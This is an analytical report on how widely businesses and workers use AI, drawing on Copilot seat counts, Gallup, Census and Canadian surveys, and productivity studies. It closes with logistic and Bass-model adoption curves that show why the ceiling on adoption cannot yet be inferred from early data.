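| January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | about 450 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | over 450 million | about 7% |

Microsoft 365 had reached 470 million seats by October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot that month. July's 30 million Copilot seats would be 6.4% of the October base, but the true share is probably higher because Microsoft has announced several large orders since July.

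Microsoft 365's installed base of 450 million is broader than Copilot's addressable market. It includes, for example, warehouse workers who need an account to check shifts but may have little use for an assistant that drafts presentations. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said the base had grown 6% in a year, mainly through small and medium-sized businesses and frontline workers. Yet *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*, published that month by Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, drew the common conclusion that because Copilot had less than 7% of the installed base, "there's lots of room for Copilot to grow".

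How many of the paid seats are used is much less clear. In early July, *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) relayed an estimate that 20% to 30% of licensed seats were in use each week. With 20 million seats, that would be four to six million people. The estimate is second-hand and predates the last ten million seats added, so it deserves little weight on its own.

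Three weeks later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a much more positive account, telling investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams". *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026) took this as a sign that Copilot had become a habit. But Nadella gave no figure, as UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* pointed out, and at least three different measures of Copilot use had circulated in seven months.

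The comparison also depends on whom Microsoft includes in the average. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 seats, and 250 people use Copilot four days a week while the other 750 never use it. Active users average four days a week, but the average across all paid seats is one day a week. Vivek's estimate and Nadella's comparison could therefore both be true.

Nadella added that customers now reach "high usage" within days of deployment instead of months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. Someone who opens Copilot once to see what it does counts as active that month, so a well-publicised launch could be enough to pass the threshold. The figure for how quickly customers reach high usage also leaves out those who never reach it.

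Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) has better evidence of regular use. In October Nadella said that daily users had increased by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) noted that the company still did not disclose the number of daily users. Some of the growth must come from new seats, and some may come from people without a paid seat, because Microsoft had just merged its business and consumer versions of Copilot. Even so, daily use could hardly have grown this fast if most buyers had been losing interest.

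Large orders make unused seats more likely, because people get a seat whether or not their job calls for one. The accounting firm EY has deployed a Microsoft suite that includes Copilot to 400,000 employees, NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff, and Volkswagen plans to give it to more than 330,000. Discounts also make unused seats more likely, because an employer loses less by buying one for everybody. The list price is $30 per user per month, but Foley says many customers pay 20% to 40% less.

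### How often people use AI at work

Gallup asks American workers every quarter how often they use AI in their jobs. The table combines Gallup's workplace AI tracker with three of its articles by Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
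| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Over the year, frequent use grew slightly more than use of any kind. In August 2026, 30% of users were daily users, up from 22% a year earlier. An investor who watched only the first column would have missed this change and seen only that adoption slowed to one point a quarter. Still, about two in five users use AI less than a few times a week, and few of them are likely to change how they work because of it.

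Employees don't necessarily use AI often just because their employer has adopted it. In Gallup's August 2026 data, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI. Even if every frequent user worked at one of those organisations, more than a third of the employees there would not be frequent users. Gallup's tracker also describes the 49% as a share of organisations, but it is a share of employees.

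People with paid access use AI more for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) covers employed Americans who had used AI in the past week. Among those on free plans, 38% used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for a subscription themselves and 76% of those whose employer provided one. Nearly a quarter of those with employer-provided subscriptions therefore used AI mainly for personal tasks. Epoch AI cautions that causation could run either way, since employees who already use AI heavily may be the ones who ask for a subscription.

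The Real-Time Population Survey measures hours of use as well as the number of users. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all work hours in the United States in May 2026. If the 45.2% of workers who used it worked as many hours as everyone else, they spent about 14% of their working time with it, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week.

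Executives reported much less use. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of senior executives used AI in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. They were surveyed the winter before, and use had been rising since early 2025, so the current figure is probably higher. Executives' use matters because they approve the budgets. A finance chief who uses a chatbot for 20 minutes a day may have a poor idea of what it does for a programmer, and so may be more willing to cut it.

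### How many tasks they use it for

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions and for a few tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Asked which tasks their workers did with generative AI, 65% of firms named three or fewer, mainly writing, analysing documents and searching for information.

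These shares count each firm equally, so they mostly describe small firms. A plumbing business with four employees may have only three functions in which AI could be useful. If it uses AI in all three, it still falls into the same 57% as a bank that uses AI in three functions out of twenty.

Employees who use AI for more purposes are much more likely to say that it helps them. Kemp's article on the second quarter of 2026 gives these figures for AI users:

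| Number of purposes | Share who say AI has made them more productive |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 45% |
| 3–4 | 66% |
| 5–6 | 78% |
| 7 or more | 90% |

Reported gains also vary by task. Among people who use AI for coding or automating processes, 77% report a gain, compared with 65% of those who use it for search or research. But only 16% of users use it for coding and 16% for automating processes, while 49% use it for search or research. The most common uses, which people can start without training or permission, seem to be somewhat less valuable.

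Kemp warns against reading the table as a sales plan for AI companies, in which moving customers from two uses to seven would double the share who benefit. People who find AI valuable look for more things to do with it, and some jobs offer more opportunities than others. A programmer who also writes reports and analyses data can easily reach seven uses, whereas a bus driver would struggle to reach two however good the tool was.

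### Whether the work changes

Among people whose employers had adopted AI, 65% told Gallup in May 2026 that it had improved their productivity and efficiency, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. Part of the gap is due to the wording, because the 14% excludes people who agreed, but not strongly.

People mostly describe changes in individual tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. In the Epoch AI survey, 27% of people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks said it had replaced some of their tasks, and 21% said they had begun doing new ones because of it. So most had kept the same tasks and presumably did them with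 some help from AI.

Bonney and colleagues found something similar when they asked firms. About two thirds of firms using AI did so only to assist workers with tasks, and 2% had cut jobs because of it. Job cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and among those that had invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between job cuts and whether individual workers used AI for more tasks. This suggests that staff numbers depend much more on what the firm reorganises than on how keen its employees are to use AI.

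In Gallup's February survey, employees at organisations that had adopted AI were more likely than others to report staff reductions (23% to 16%), but also more likely to report hiring (34% to 28%). Organisations that adopt AI may simply change more in general, and Gallup did not ask whether AI had caused the reductions. The pattern is more worrying at organisations with at least 10,000 employees, where 33% of staff reported reductions if the organisation had adopted AI and 23% if it hadn't.

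### Whether costs or output change

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks to get high response rates and asked executives in each country the same questions. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee.

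The 89% probably includes firms that do not use AI, which could hardly have reported an effect. If it includes all of them, about 84% of the firms that did use AI saw no effect on productivity and 16% saw some, which is only slightly better.

The three-year window also began around the time ChatGPT appeared, so many of these firms must have used generative AI for only part of it. The survey ended before the products of 2026 came out, including the version of Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks, which Microsoft released to all business customers in June.

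The same executives expect much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. About half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from producing the same amount with fewer people. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

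Three quarters of these executives expect their firm to use AI at some point in the next three years, only six percentage points more than the share already using it. If they are right, most of the gains will have to come from firms that have AI today and learn to do more with it. An AI company could still sell a great deal to those firms, but its growth would come from existing customers spending more, so the number of firms without AI would be of little help in forecasting it.

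The British government's second survey of AI adoption, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 businesses, interviewed by telephone between January 7 and April 21, 2026. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. But only 14% rated AI as highly or critically important, and 64% saw no immediate effect on operating costs.

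Rapid growth partly explains these low scores. Only 16% of businesses used AI in early 2025, so at least half of those using it in 2026 had started since then. New users tend to be experimenting, so they pull down the average even if earlier users are getting more out of AI every month. Grouping businesses by the year they adopted AI would separate the effect of new users from changes among earlier ones.

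Economists at the European Central Bank analysed answers from about 6,000 euro area firms in 12 countries in June and December 2025. Around 70% of the firms used AI to some extent, but only 7%, or one in ten of those using it, said they used it significantly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*.

The economists found no statistically significant difference in productivity overall between firms that used AI and those that didn't. In technology sectors, though, firms that used AI even a little were more likely to report higher productivity, and those making significant use of it also expected further gains. Firms making significant use of AI in any sector expected stronger growth in sales and investment. They found no sign of job losses, and firms using AI expected to hire.

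Executives may misjudge how AI has affected their firm, so records kept for other purposes are a useful check. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The study covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, such as teaching, journalism and software development. Workers said they saved about 3% of their time, but by 2024 chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the study could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. These records don't measure output, so firms could have produced more without any change in pay or hours. The chatbots of 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

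Some results are more positive. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect of AI on earnings. But that effect could be very small, and the respondents were often the people who had championed the spending.

### Where the saved time goes

Workers report saving time, while most executives see no change in productivity, and both may be right. The Real-Time Population Survey estimated that generative AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in May 2026. Workers who used it saved about 5% of their hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. Each hour they spent using AI saved them roughly 21 minutes.

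In similar survey results from the Census Bureau, about 55% of workers used AI on the job, and a third of those said it saved them one to two hours on their assignments, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. Microsoft cites a much larger effect at NHS England, where a trial "saved employees an average of 43 minutes per day". That is more than three and a half hours in a five-day week, almost twice the average for American users. The figure comes from a seller describing its biggest health care customer, so it may not be typical.

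A saving of 2.2% would be hard to see in a company's accounts even if all of it turned into output. If AI raised sales by 2.2% at a firm with 50 employees and annual sales of $10 million, sales per employee would rise from $200,000 to $204,400. Losing one medium-sized customer, or raising prices by 3%, would hide the change. An executive who reports no effect may mean only that they didn't notice one.

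Much of the time saved probably never becomes output. An employee who finishes a report an hour early might start the next one, improve the first, answer emails or go home. Unless the firm takes on more work or does the same work with fewer people, its costs and sales stay the same. The employee still benefits, and might object strongly to losing the tool, but that benefit does not appear in sales per employee.

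People who use AI also differ from those who don't. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity, but were also more likely to hold good jobs already. Yotzov and colleagues likewise find that more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI. If we simply compared users with non-users, we would therefore credit AI with advantages that users already had.

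### Room to sell more, or seats to cancel

Shallow use can be a reason to expect more spending. A firm that has AI in three functions could extend it to ten, and an employee who uses it weekly could use it daily. The seller has already passed the firm's security reviews and signed a contract, so selling more to that firm should be easier than finding a new customer. Daily use has risen in both Gallup's and Microsoft's figures, which supports this view.

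Unused seats can equally be a reason to expect cancellations. At the list price, the firm with 1,000 Copilot seats and 250 users pays $30,000 a month, or $120 per active user. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, each user has to save about two and a half hours a month to cover this. Typical users in the Real-Time Population Survey say they save about eight, so the purchase looks worthwhile. But the firm could cancel the 750 idle seats, pay $7,500 a month and lose none of the benefit. Microsoft's revenue from this customer would fall by three quarters even though the product worked well for everyone who used it.

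If the 750 idle employees started using Copilot heavily, the firm would gain a lot, but Microsoft would earn nothing extra because the firm already pays for their seats. Microsoft's computing costs would also rise. Idle seats are therefore more a risk to revenue than a source of growth.

Under usage-based pricing, the seller earns more when customers use AI more, but customers can also cut their spending at any time without waiting for a renewal date. Microsoft is moving from charging only for seats to also charging for heavier use, and the number of Copilot customers paying such charges grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office workers to take to this more slowly than programmers did.

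Some firms may be spending on AI because their competitors are. In an experiment within the December 2025 survey, the European Central Bank's economists told some firms, chosen at random, how much their competitors had invested in AI. Those firms raised their own planned investment by nearly two percentage points, though they had learned nothing directly about whether AI would work for them. A competitor's investment can reasonably suggest that a technology is useful, and about 80% of firms had underestimated how widely others in their position used AI. But if firms buy because their competitors do, they might also cut back together.

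There is little sign of such a retreat so far. Among businesses on Ramp, new customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have more than replaced those who cancel, and Copilot's paid seats doubled between January and July. Many of those seats are too new to have come up for renewal. A customer who signed an annual contract in the quarter to June 2026 won't decide whether to renew until spring 2027.

### Does reorganising work just take years?

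Defenders of the spending reply that results take time. Factories did not gain much from electric motors until they rearranged their machines, and firms may need years to redesign jobs around AI. Nadella, whose company sells AI tools, made a similar argument in October when he called the spread of AI through large companies "a decadelong thing". On this view, a lack of results after three years is to be expected.

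The reply is plausible, but it would fit almost any disappointing result, including early results from a technology that never raises productivity. One test is whether the firms that have reorganised the most are already benefiting more than those that have only bought licences.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions and tasks, and invested more in changing their operations, performed better commercially. The euro-area results for technology firms are similar. Neither study can establish that AI caused the difference, because well-run firms are likely both to perform better and to adopt new tools more thoroughly. A stronger test would follow the same firms over several years and check whether their performance improved after they reorganised.

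Even if the reply is right, the delay is a problem for sellers. A firm that needs five years to reorganise must renew an annual contract four times before it sees the full benefit. Each time, someone has to defend the cost with evidence like that in the British survey. Cheap seats are easier to defend, which may be one reason for Microsoft's discounts, and employees who like the tool will help make the case. But a downturn in the second year could end many of these projects before they pay off.

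The gains reported later in 2026 are mostly in time saved, and they suggest that the executives' forecasts are plausible. American executives expected AI to raise productivity by about 2.3% over three years. By May 2026, American workers said generative AI was already saving them 2.2% of their hours. If firms turned that time into output or lower costs, they could come close to the forecast without better tools or new users.

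## Who are the non-users, and would they buy?

In early November 2026, three in four American firms still did not report using AI. How many of them would buy it depends on what kind of work they do and why they have not adopted it. People who argue that low adoption leaves the market room to grow count all of them as possible customers.

### Where the non-users are

AI use is lowest in sectors where people mostly work with materials, vehicles and goods. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) gives national Census rates by sector for the winter of 2025–26. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has similar rates for the 12 months to spring 2026.

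| Sector | US firms using AI | Canadian firms using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 38% | 42.3% |
| Professional services | 34% | 32.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 40.4% |
| Construction | 9% | 9.2% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 5% | 4.5% |

The two countries' adoption rates are not strictly comparable, because the Canadian question covers a longer period but only AI used to produce goods or deliver services, and the American survey leaves out farms. But the same sectors have high and low rates in both countries, which suggests that adoption depends more on the type of work than on anything specific to American business. Other American sectors with low rates include transportation at 8%, manufacturing at 12% and retail at 13%.

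About 95% of the firms that do not report using AI have fewer than 50 employees, according to an estimate that combines the Census rates for October 2026 with the distribution of American firms by size. These small firms employ only about 31% of the people who work at non-using firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of non-using firms but employ about half of those people. A company that sells seats would therefore find about half of its potential new users at these larger firms.

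Some of those large firms probably use AI already, because this calculation counts "do not know" answers as non-use. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, analysed the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, a set of extra questions that ran from December 2023 to February 2024. Firms that answered "do not know" averaged 49 employees, compared with 19 for those that answered "no".

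Non-users that expected to remain non-users had 18 employees on average, while those that planned to adopt AI had 36. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox* finds that, among businesses with fewer than ten employees, people working alone and firms with little digital infrastructure are the least likely to adopt. A business that keeps its appointments in a paper diary would have to computerise them before an AI assistant could manage them.

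### Why they do not plan to use AI

In the second supplement, from November 2025 to February 2026, 21.6% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, 56.2% did not and 22.2% were unsure. The Census Bureau asked only the firms that answered "no" why, and they could choose more than one reason.

Smith gives North Carolina firms' reasons for not planning to use AI. The state is within about one percentage point of the national rate on all six measures of use and plans in the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the country. Firms with similar plans could still have different reasons, so the state's figures are only a guide to the national ones. The table compares the state's figures with the national results of the first supplement. Its last two columns show each share multiplied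 by the proportion of firms that had no plans to use AI, which was 70.6% in the first supplement and 56.4% in North Carolina in the second.

| Reason | Firms with no plans, US, 2023–24 | Firms with no plans, North Carolina, 2025–26 | All firms, US, 2023–24 | All firms, North Carolina, 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not applicable to the business | 80.9% | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge | 7.3% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
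| Privacy or security | 6.6% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| Technology not mature enough | 6.1% | 13% | 4% | 7% |
| Too expensive | 4.1% | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 2.9% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The share of all firms that consider AI inapplicable fell from 57% to about 36%. Part of the fall must come from the November 2025 wording change, since a hairdresser who has no use for AI in cutting hair may still see a use for it in advertising.

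Some of the fall may be real, because the other reasons became more common. A firm that worries about customer data has probably thought about giving that data to an AI tool. This is progress for a seller, because answering a specific worry is easier than persuading someone who sees no use for the product.

JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) reported that nearly 82% of the smallest firms called AI "not applicable", which is much higher than North Carolina's 63% and hard to reconcile with it. Firms with fewer than five employees make up about 60% of American employers, so if 82% of them gave this answer, an overall share of 63% would mean that only about 35% of larger firms did. Canadian data show no such gap, with 41.4% of businesses with one to four employees and 41.0% of those with five to 19 saying AI was not relevant to them. The 82%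 is also close to the 80.9% that the first supplement found for firms of all sizes combined, so it may be that older figure, mislabeled as one for the smallest firms.

The Canadian survey is a better check on the overall level. Across businesses of all sizes, 40.0% said AI was not relevant, close to North Carolina's 36%. The share was 21.3% among businesses with at least 100 employees, so even some fairly large employers see no use for it.

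Few non-users appear to be staying away because they tried AI and were disappointed. In the first supplement, only 0.9% of firms with no plans to use AI said it had failed to meet their expectations, although far fewer firms had tried it by then.

Some people reject AI because they object to it. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) studied comments from a 2024 survey of small American firms and found attitudes ranging from enthusiasm to opposition. The survey included self-employed people with no staff, for whom the firm's decision is a personal one. But the comments don't show how common opposition is, and the Census Bureau did not include a general objection to AI among the reasons firms could choose. If objectors chose "concerns about bias" or "other" in the first supplement, they made up at most about 7% of firms with no plans to use AI. Other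 objectors may have chosen "not applicable" because it was the quickest way to finish the form.

### What a seller can do about each reason

Cutting prices would win over few of these firms. If a price cut persuaded every firm that finds AI too expensive, the adoption rate would rise by about four percentage points. Suppose 25 of every 100 firms pay for AI and all spend the same amount. Unless existing customers used more, adding four firms would increase revenue only if the price fell by less than 14%.

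Cost may be a bigger barrier than non-users' answers suggest, because a firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to find out what it costs. In Canada, firms in information and cultural industries were the most likely to use AI and the most likely to name cost as a barrier (23.6%, compared with 10.6% of all businesses). So some firms that now call AI irrelevant might object to the price once they found a use for it.

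Training can help firms that don't know what AI can do, which are about 12% of all firms if North Carolina is typical. A small business on a $20-a-month plan, though, pays too little to cover many hours of a trainer's time. Large firms can justify the expense more easily, but they are a tiny share of the non-users.

Privacy concerns need a different response, such as a contract that forbids the seller from training its models on a customer's data. These concerns are more common in larger businesses. In Canada, 30.0% of businesses with at least 100 employees named privacy or cybersecurity as a barrier, compared with 11.6% of the smallest. A seller that solved this problem could gain many seats from relatively few contracts. Firms that consider the technology immature may change their minds without special effort from sellers if the products keep improving.

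A discount or a training class is unlikely to persuade a firm to buy a product if it correctly believes it has no use for it. Bonney and colleagues suggested in 2024 that barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners might not yet see a use for AI, but that new applications could change this. A barber might well pay a software company for a program that uses AI to answer the phone and book appointments. The AI company would then earn only what the software company paid to use its model.

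### Does "not applicable" mean never?

A firm has to know what AI can do before it can judge whether AI applies to its work. Bonney and colleagues warned that some firms that lacked this knowledge may have answered "not applicable" in the first supplement. A survey by ICIC, a non-profit that supports businesses in poorer urban areas, suggests that this could be common. Hujber reports that 71.9% of small-business owners who did not use AI said they didn't know enough about new digital tools, while 33.6% said AI was not useful for their business. The Census data show the opposite order. The two surveys reached different businesses and worded their options differently, but firms that say AI isn't useful don't always know enough about it to judge.

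People once said much the same about the internet. In spring 2002, Pew Research Center (2003) asked offline Americans about their plans, and 56% believed they would never go online. InternetNews' *Internet Not For Everyone* reports that 52% of them said they did not want the internet or did not need it. Pew found that this indifference often came from misconceptions about what the web and email offered.

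Some reluctant people later went online. New users told Pew Research Center that classes at community technology centres had attracted them, especially free or cheap ones with personal attention. Older people liked classes without experienced youngsters beside them. This supports the view that training can persuade people who see no need for a technology, though the teaching had to suit them.

It is harder to say how many people changed their minds. About 40% of American adults were offline in 2002, and those who expected never to go online made up roughly 22% of all adults. By May 2013, only 15% of adults were offline (Pew Research Center, 2013). These figures suggest, but do not establish, that at least a third of the refusers had gone online.

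But the refusers were older than average, and many died in those 11 years, while younger people who had grown up with the internet became adults. Suppose a third of the refusers had died by 2013 and none of the survivors had gone online. The survivors would then have been about 13% of the larger adult population, still within the 15% who were offline. So the totals are consistent with either many or very few refusers having gone online. Finding out which would require surveying the same people repeatedly.

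New firms also replace old ones, and in the Chase data new firms start paying for AI much sooner than older ones did. If an old dry cleaner that never used AI closes and a new one opens with an AI booking system, the adoption rate rises even though no non-user has started using AI. AI companies gain a customer whether a non-user adopts AI or is replaced by a firm that uses it, but they can't make old firms close sooner.

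Many people also stayed offline for a long time. In 2013, 34% of offline adults said the internet was not relevant to them, and 32% cited reasons related to difficulty using it. Expense was the reason for 19% and lack of access for 7%, according to Next TV's *Pew Study*. Only 8% of offline adults wanted to start using the internet.

Pew later gave free internet-connected tablets to 112 people who had never been online, when about 12% of American adults were still offline. The Benton Institute's *First-time internet users* describes how some ventured online and enjoyed learning new things, some had trouble with the tablets, and others explored no further once they had access. The sample is small, but it shows that giving people a free product isn't always enough to get them to use it.

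*Are Internet non-users a volunteer underclass?*, from the Center for the Digital Future, found that about 9% of non-users named expense as their reason for being offline in both 2000 and 2017. Lower prices could still have had an effect, because people whose only obstacle was price would have gone online as it fell and stopped being counted as non-users. Similarly, few firms today name cost as their reason for not using AI, partly because the most price-sensitive firms have already adopted cheap or free versions.

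In 2002, Pew found that 17% of offline Americans had used the internet and quit. Another 20% were "Net Evaders", who proudly rejected the online world but were happy for others to pass on information from it. A restaurant owner who refuses to use AI may likewise have an accountant who relies on it. The restaurant would count as an untapped customer, even though an AI company already earns money from work done for it.

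The internet also became more useful to each person, and harder to avoid, as friends, shops and banks went online. AI may lack this advantage. A roofer gains little from a chatbot just because other roofers have one. The roofer might still feel pressure to adopt AI if competitors used it to send quotes faster, but that pressure would depend on AI being useful in roofing.

### How well do firms predict their own use?

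The Census Bureau also asks firms about their plans to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares those plans with what happened from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations.

In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. The table adds other cases with data on both plans and outcomes. The Canadian plans are assumed to include firms already using AI.

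| Country and date of plans | Share expecting to use AI | Share using AI later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, February 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% at the end of 2024 |
| US, early 2025 | about 9% | about 9% by the end of June 2025 |
| US, fourth quarter of 2025 | just over 20% | just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Canada, third quarter of 2024 | 10.6% | 12.2% in the second quarter of 2025 |
| Canada, third quarter of 2025 | 14.5% | 19.2% in the second quarter of 2026 |

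Canadian firms underestimated their future AI use both times, and by nearly five percentage points in 2025. Statistics Canada had found that 66.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI in the following year and 18.9% were uncertain. The additional users must have come from these two groups, and there were enough uncertain firms to account for all of them.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that American firms' predictions of their AI use were within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. A two-point error matters much more when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do. Finance and professional services firms still underestimated the growth in their AI use in late 2025, so even an accurate national forecast could mislead a company that sells mainly to banks or law firms.

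Highfill and Samuels interpret the improvement as a sign that firms are learning to judge what AI can do for them, but say a longer series is needed to confirm this. The series break in November 2025 further weakens the evidence. The improvement may also reflect steadier growth, which would be easier to predict even if firms had learned nothing.

The total can be accurate even if some individual firms predicted wrongly. Suppose 20 firms in 100 expect to use AI, and six months later 20 do. Five of the firms with plans may have dropped them, while five without plans started using AI. These errors cancel in the total, but a salesperson who called only on the firms with plans would have missed a quarter of the actual users. Because the Census Bureau surveys the same firms repeatedly, its researchers could check how often this happens.

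Stated plans are therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting the national rate six months ahead, but a weak basis for longer forecasts, because a firm with no plans for the next six months may still adopt AI later. The plans also don't suggest that lagging sectors are about to catch up. In May 2026, about 14% of retailers used AI and about 17% expected to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau.

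The best prospects are probably the firms that were unsure whether they would use AI. In the first supplement they had 36 employees on average, twice as many as firms that expected not to use it. Together with the firms that expected to use AI, they made up 43.8% of American firms in the winter of 2025–26. The adoption rate had reached 25.0% by November 2026, so it could grow by about 75% before any firm that had answered "no" had to change its mind. To go further, AI companies would have to win over firms that had answered "no", most of which saw no use for their products, or wait for new firms to replace them.

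## Can an early adoption curve show where adoption will stop?

Firms' plans cover only the next six months, so longer forecasts need another method. A common one is to extend the adoption curve in the shape that earlier technologies followed. UBS did a version of this when it noted that smartphone adoption rose from 10% to 68% in five years. The method works reasonably well once growth has clearly slowed. Before then, curves that level off at very different adoption rates look almost the same.

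### Why adoption tends to follow an S

The share of people using a successful technology usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. Plotted over time, this makes an S-curve.

One explanation for the shape of an adoption curve is that technology spreads through contact between users and non-users. When hardly anyone has the technology, few people can show it to others. Growth is fastest when about half of the eventual users have it, because many people can then pass it on and many others still don't have it. The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed a model of this kind in 1961, borrowed from the study of epidemics. In this model, a non-user's chance of switching depends on how many neighbours have already switched (Sutch 2008, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*).

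The other explanation is that users differ in what they gain and what they pay. A firm adopts once the benefit exceeds the cost. If a few firms would gain a lot, most a moderate amount and a few very little, then as the price steadily falls, the firms with the most to gain adopt first, followed by the large middle group and then those with the least to gain. This also produces an S-curve, even if firms never talk to each other.

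If adoption spreads through contact between firms, many firms without AI would already gain from it but have yet to see a convincing example, so adoption would keep growing even if the products never improved. If adoption depends instead on how benefits and costs differ between firms, those that would gain have mostly adopted already, and growth stops when the products stop getting better or cheaper. An S-curve fits both explanations. *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* reopened the debate with data on corn, tractors, computers and heart attack treatment, four decades after economists and sociologists first disagreed about it.

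### The two standard formulas

The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The growth parameter r sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K. Adoption grows at a rate of r × A × (1 − A/K) per year, which is close to r × A while A is much smaller than K and falls towards zero as A approaches K.

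The room to grow is therefore K − A, the ceiling minus current adoption. With 24.6% of firms using AI, a ceiling of 35% would leave 10.4 percentage points of growth. People often subtract current adoption from 100% instead, which gives 75.4 points.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the other standard model in 1969, to forecast first purchases of new products:

yearly increase in A = (p + q × A/K) × (K − A)

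A and K mean the same as before. The coefficient p measures the influence of advertising and other outside sources, which applies even when nobody has the product yet. The coefficient q measures the influence of existing adopters, which grows with their share of the eventual total, A/K. The last bracket represents those who have yet to adopt. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic, with q in place of r.

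With a ceiling of 50%, p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, adoption calculated a year at a time rises by 1.5 points in the first year, 2.0 in the second and 2.7 in the third. With a ceiling of 100%, p at 0.015 and q at 0.38, it also rises by 1.5, 2.0 and 2.7 points. After three years of data, an analyst could not tell whether the product would reach half of the market or all of it.

The Bass model has another limitation here. It counts first purchases, so nobody in it ever gives up, whereas the Census rate can fall.

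### Two ceilings through the same data

The Census rate was 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in late September 2026, according to the figures that Kent Applied compiles. The question was the same both times. To draw a logistic curve through the two readings, choose a ceiling and rearrange the formula:

ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − t0)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a ceiling of 35%, the left side is ln(17.3/17.7), or −0.02, at the first reading and ln(24.6/10.4), or 0.86, at the second. The readings are 0.88 years apart, so r is about 1.0 a year. With a ceiling of 90%, r is about 0.52 a year. A low ceiling with fast growth and a high ceiling with slow growth fit the two readings equally well.

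| Date | Ceiling 35%, r = 1.0 | Ceiling 90%, r = 0.52 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early November 2025 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Mid-April 2026 | 21.1% | 20.7% |
| Late September 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Late September 2027 | 30.3% | 34.9% |
| Late September 2028 | 33.1% | 46.4% |

These curves are an illustration and not a forecast. Nothing in the data favours 35% or 90% over the values in between.

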